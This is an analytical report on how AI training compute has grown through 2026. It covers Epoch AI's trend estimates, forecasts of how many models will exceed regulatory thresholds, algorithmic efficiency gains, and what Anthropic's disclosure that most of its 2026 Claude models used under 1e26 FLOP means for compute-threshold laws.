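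Epoch AI calculated that keeping up fourfold annual growth after 2027 would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thought this possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Companies could still devote more of their chips to training, but only by taking them away from experiments and paying customers.

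### Counting models above a threshold

Some legal requirements apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025, set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. As training compute grows, more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 1e26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals.

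Kumar and Manning's forecast also uses a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, but it describes the compute used for all AI work and isn't Epoch's rate for notable models. They took a weighted average of two estimates. One is the 6.3-fold yearly growth in the combined training compute of models in Epoch's database from 2017 to 2023. The other, which they gave three times the weight, is the AI 2027 project's forecast of 3.4-fold growth.

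They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They also assumed that the largest model would receive between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute. They distributed the rest as in past years, when models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90 percent of the total.

Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. But they fitted the forecast to data from 2017 to 2023, so this check has the same weakness as Epoch's test with GPT-4. The forecast count would depend much less on the growth rate if the threshold moved with the frontier. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far, their median forecast would be a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

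A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) presented an interactive forecasting tool that starts from the largest training run instead of the total supply. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6 times a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion and 235 notable models have exceeded 1e26 FLOP. The count falls to 61 if investment stalls at $30 billion and few developers keep up, and rises to 528 if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and many developers compete. The researchers first assumed $300 billion for the median scenario but lowered it after finding that training all the projected models would take too much power.

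In the median scenario, the largest training runs will use far more than 1e26 FLOP by 2030. The number of models above that threshold therefore depends less on spending on the largest run than on how many notable models developers release and how they divide compute among them. It also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a regulator might count them as two.

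### From compute to capability

Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do also have to allow for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. They often combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a reference date

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year. If training compute itself grows four to five times a year, effective compute grows 24 to 30 times a year.

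To reach this estimate, the researchers first combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed a simple relationship:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated by comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation shared algorithms and data. The average value of k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

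On this scale, fourfold to fivefold growth in compute adds 0.23 to 0.27 points a year, slightly less than better algorithms add. Their sum is close to the 0.55 points a year that frontier models gained. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because b is defined as the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

The range around sixfold runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations give central estimates of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. In a forecast of effective compute, this uncertainty is far larger than the difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth in training compute.

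Multiplying the two rates also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a central question in the debate over whether software improvements alone could rapidly accelerate AI. If the most important improvements help only in large training runs, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A forecast that lowered the compute rate but kept the sixfold algorithmic gain would then underestimate the slowdown.

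## Has training compute kept growing at this rate since May 2024?

The largest known training run was on Epoch AI's trend in July 2025. As of September 2026, Epoch knew of no larger run, although the trend implied one several times as large by then. The most capable models have meanwhile used far less compute than the trend suggests, even though AI companies have kept raising their total spending on compute.

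Epoch AI has not lowered its estimate. Its November 2026 dashboard puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, the top of the range Epoch recommended in 2024. Epoch's key findings give a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The dashboard also shows that the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold, but this isn't separate evidence, because fivefold annual growth produces that increase in under six years.

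A slope fitted to data from 2020 onward is a poor guide to growth in 2025 and 2026 because it averages over the whole period. Suppose developers released models evenly from 2020 to 2026, and training compute grew fivefold a year until mid-2025 and then stopped growing. A straight line fitted to all seven years would still show growth of about 4.1 times a year, which is within Epoch's interval. If the database had fewer estimates for recent models than for older ones, the slowdown would be even harder to see.

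### The largest runs

A more direct test is to project growth from Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP in December 2023 and compare the result with the largest training run Epoch knows of.

| | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 4.5e26 | 6.5e26 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| December 2026 | 3e27 | 6e27 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |

Grok 4 is a fairer test than GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra because xAI released it after Epoch had published its growth rate. But it is only one model, and its compute is uncertain. Epoch allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even for well-documented models. If the same margin applies to Grok 4, annual growth since Gemini Ultra could have been anywhere from 2.1-fold to 8.5-fold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions, which it calls dubious, that xAI had completed a run of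 1e27 FLOP, and other estimates closer to 1e26.

The trend implies that the largest training run as of December 2026 uses 6 to 12 times as much compute as Grok 4. If Grok 4 is still the largest, training compute has grown an average of only 2.2-fold a year since Gemini Ultra.

A shortage of chips explains part of the delay. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that OpenAI had started that year with around 500,000 AI chips, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would probably have had to commit about half its chips to the run for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and paying customers. He said this would have been "pretty irresponsible", and he expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. On the 2024 trend, the largest run would have reached that size between late 2025 and early 2026, so he was forecasting a delay of about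 a year. His forecast covered only pre-training, and later stages of training could push a model's total past 1e27 FLOP sooner.

By November 2026 at least one company had enough hardware to return to the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second, so at 30 percent utilisation the whole site could complete a training run of about 3.5e27 FLOP in three months. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so a run of that size may already have taken place without being reported.

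### The best models are no longer the largest

Epoch's trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not necessarily the most capable. By 2025, the two groups clearly differed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Their compute therefore grew at most 1.6-fold a year, while that of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

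The change is clearest in OpenAI's models. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI attributes this to a shift from pre-training, in which a model learns from large bodies of text, to post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million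 on post-training could now match earlier performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training requires specially prepared data and many experiments, and both the experiments and the training are slower on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that most of the chips available for serving customers could not efficiently run models as large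 as the available training compute would justify.

Data that Anthropic published in December 2026 support the post-training explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examined pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports how loss compared with capability for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Additional pretraining had improved its predictions, but o3 gained more from reinforcement learning.

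Progress did not slow as a result. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### Did GPT-6 return to the trend?

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up within eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

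OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not disclosed its training compute, so the prediction remains unsettled. The closest evidence comes from pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026 onward, about seven times as fast.

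A larger training run would lower the loss, but so would better algorithms or data. Anthropic's loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, when most of its new models used less than 1e26 FLOP. OpenAI's faster progress is therefore consistent with a much larger training run for GPT-6 but doesn't show that there was one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had been the main source of progress in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed the same limit on social media that day and said that many of the models had used considerably less. That limit is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 and about a thirtieth of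 the lower trend prediction for December 2026.

Epoch's trend could still be right, because it concerns only the largest training runs, and a company can build leading models without making one of them. Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth were large models that did not lead, and efficient Claude models would be leading models that were not among the largest. On this reading, Anthropic's figures imply a wider gap between the best models and the largest runs, but don't change estimates of how large those runs are.

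The disclosure also raises doubts about the trend's most recent data points. Outsiders estimate the compute of other secretive developers in much the same way as Anthropic's, from reports about chips, prices and model sizes. If they have underestimated efficiency across the industry, their recent figures will all be too high, which would inflate the measured growth rate. If every estimate for 2025 and 2026 were three times too high, and models were spread evenly since 2020, correcting the error would reduce a fitted rate of 5 times a year to about 4.1. If only one in five of those estimates were too high, the rate would fall to about 4.8. Measured growth since 2023 is more sensitive to such errors than the long-run trend. A threefold overestimate in 2026 alone would make a true rate of 3.5 times a year look like 5.

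It is also unclear how far Anthropic's largest models fall below the old estimates, because the disclosure concerns only "most" of its models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, an outside commentator who publishes his own estimates of frontier models' compute, replied that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guessed that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company had postponed to January 2027, would use about 1.5e27 FLOP. These are guesses, and Nesov had just revised several of them downward because of the disclosure. Even 1.5e27 FLOP would be only half the lower trend prediction for December 2026.

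### Operations that are hard to count

Changes in how developers train models have made training compute harder to define and to estimate. When post-training made up about 1% of the total, a researcher could ignore it and estimate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at each task, and an outsider would need to know how many it generated and how long they were. Epoch treated the AlphaGo programs as exceptions because they generated training data in this way, but the practice is much more common now.

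Synthetic data also make a model's training compute harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If the larger model took 5e26 FLOP and the smaller one 5e25, including the larger model's compute would raise the smaller model's total elevenfold. If the larger model helped train several others, adding that compute to each total would also count the same operations repeatedly.

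Developers may also keep training an existing model and release the result under a new version number. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, the total for Fable 5.2 should include Fable 5.0's training, but adding the two models' totals would count that training twice.

FLOP counts also depend on the number format used in training. Chips can perform more operations per second if they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and a standard count treats both kinds of operation alike. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3e26 operations in an 8-bit format, on about 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, he guessed that it had used the equivalent of about 25,000 chips and a 16-bit format. An H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit, so half the chips would perform a quarter of the operations,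 about 7.5e25. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, so a developer switching to 8-bit could record 4.4 times as much training compute without using more chips or training for longer.

### Company spending

Spending on compute has grown much faster than the compute of the best models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expected both companies' computing capacity to grow about fourfold during 2026, because newer chips deliver more computation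 for the same money and power.

A single training run takes up only a small part of the spending, so this kind of growth is different from growth in training runs, though the similar rates make the two easy to confuse. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million for 5e26 FLOP. At that price, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost $100 million, or about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent in one quarter.

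Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

Research compute also complicates the claim that better algorithms, rather than compute, drive progress. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

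(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, quadrupling research compute would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues in response that the share falls below 50 percent once the growth in research compute is taken into account. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their exact values, a company can turn more compute into better models without expanding its largest training run.

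### Compute thresholds

This is a problem for laws that identify frontier models by the size of a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its internal research.

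When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 1e26 threshold a starting point. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Limiting the rule to large developers would exempt small companies whose models exceed the lower threshold.

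A lower threshold would also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today would take 1e25 in about 15 months. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as how much compute a training run used.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters face a similar difficulty. backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0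 took 3e26 FLOP and the newest techniques reduce that threefold, a developer would still need 1e26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.
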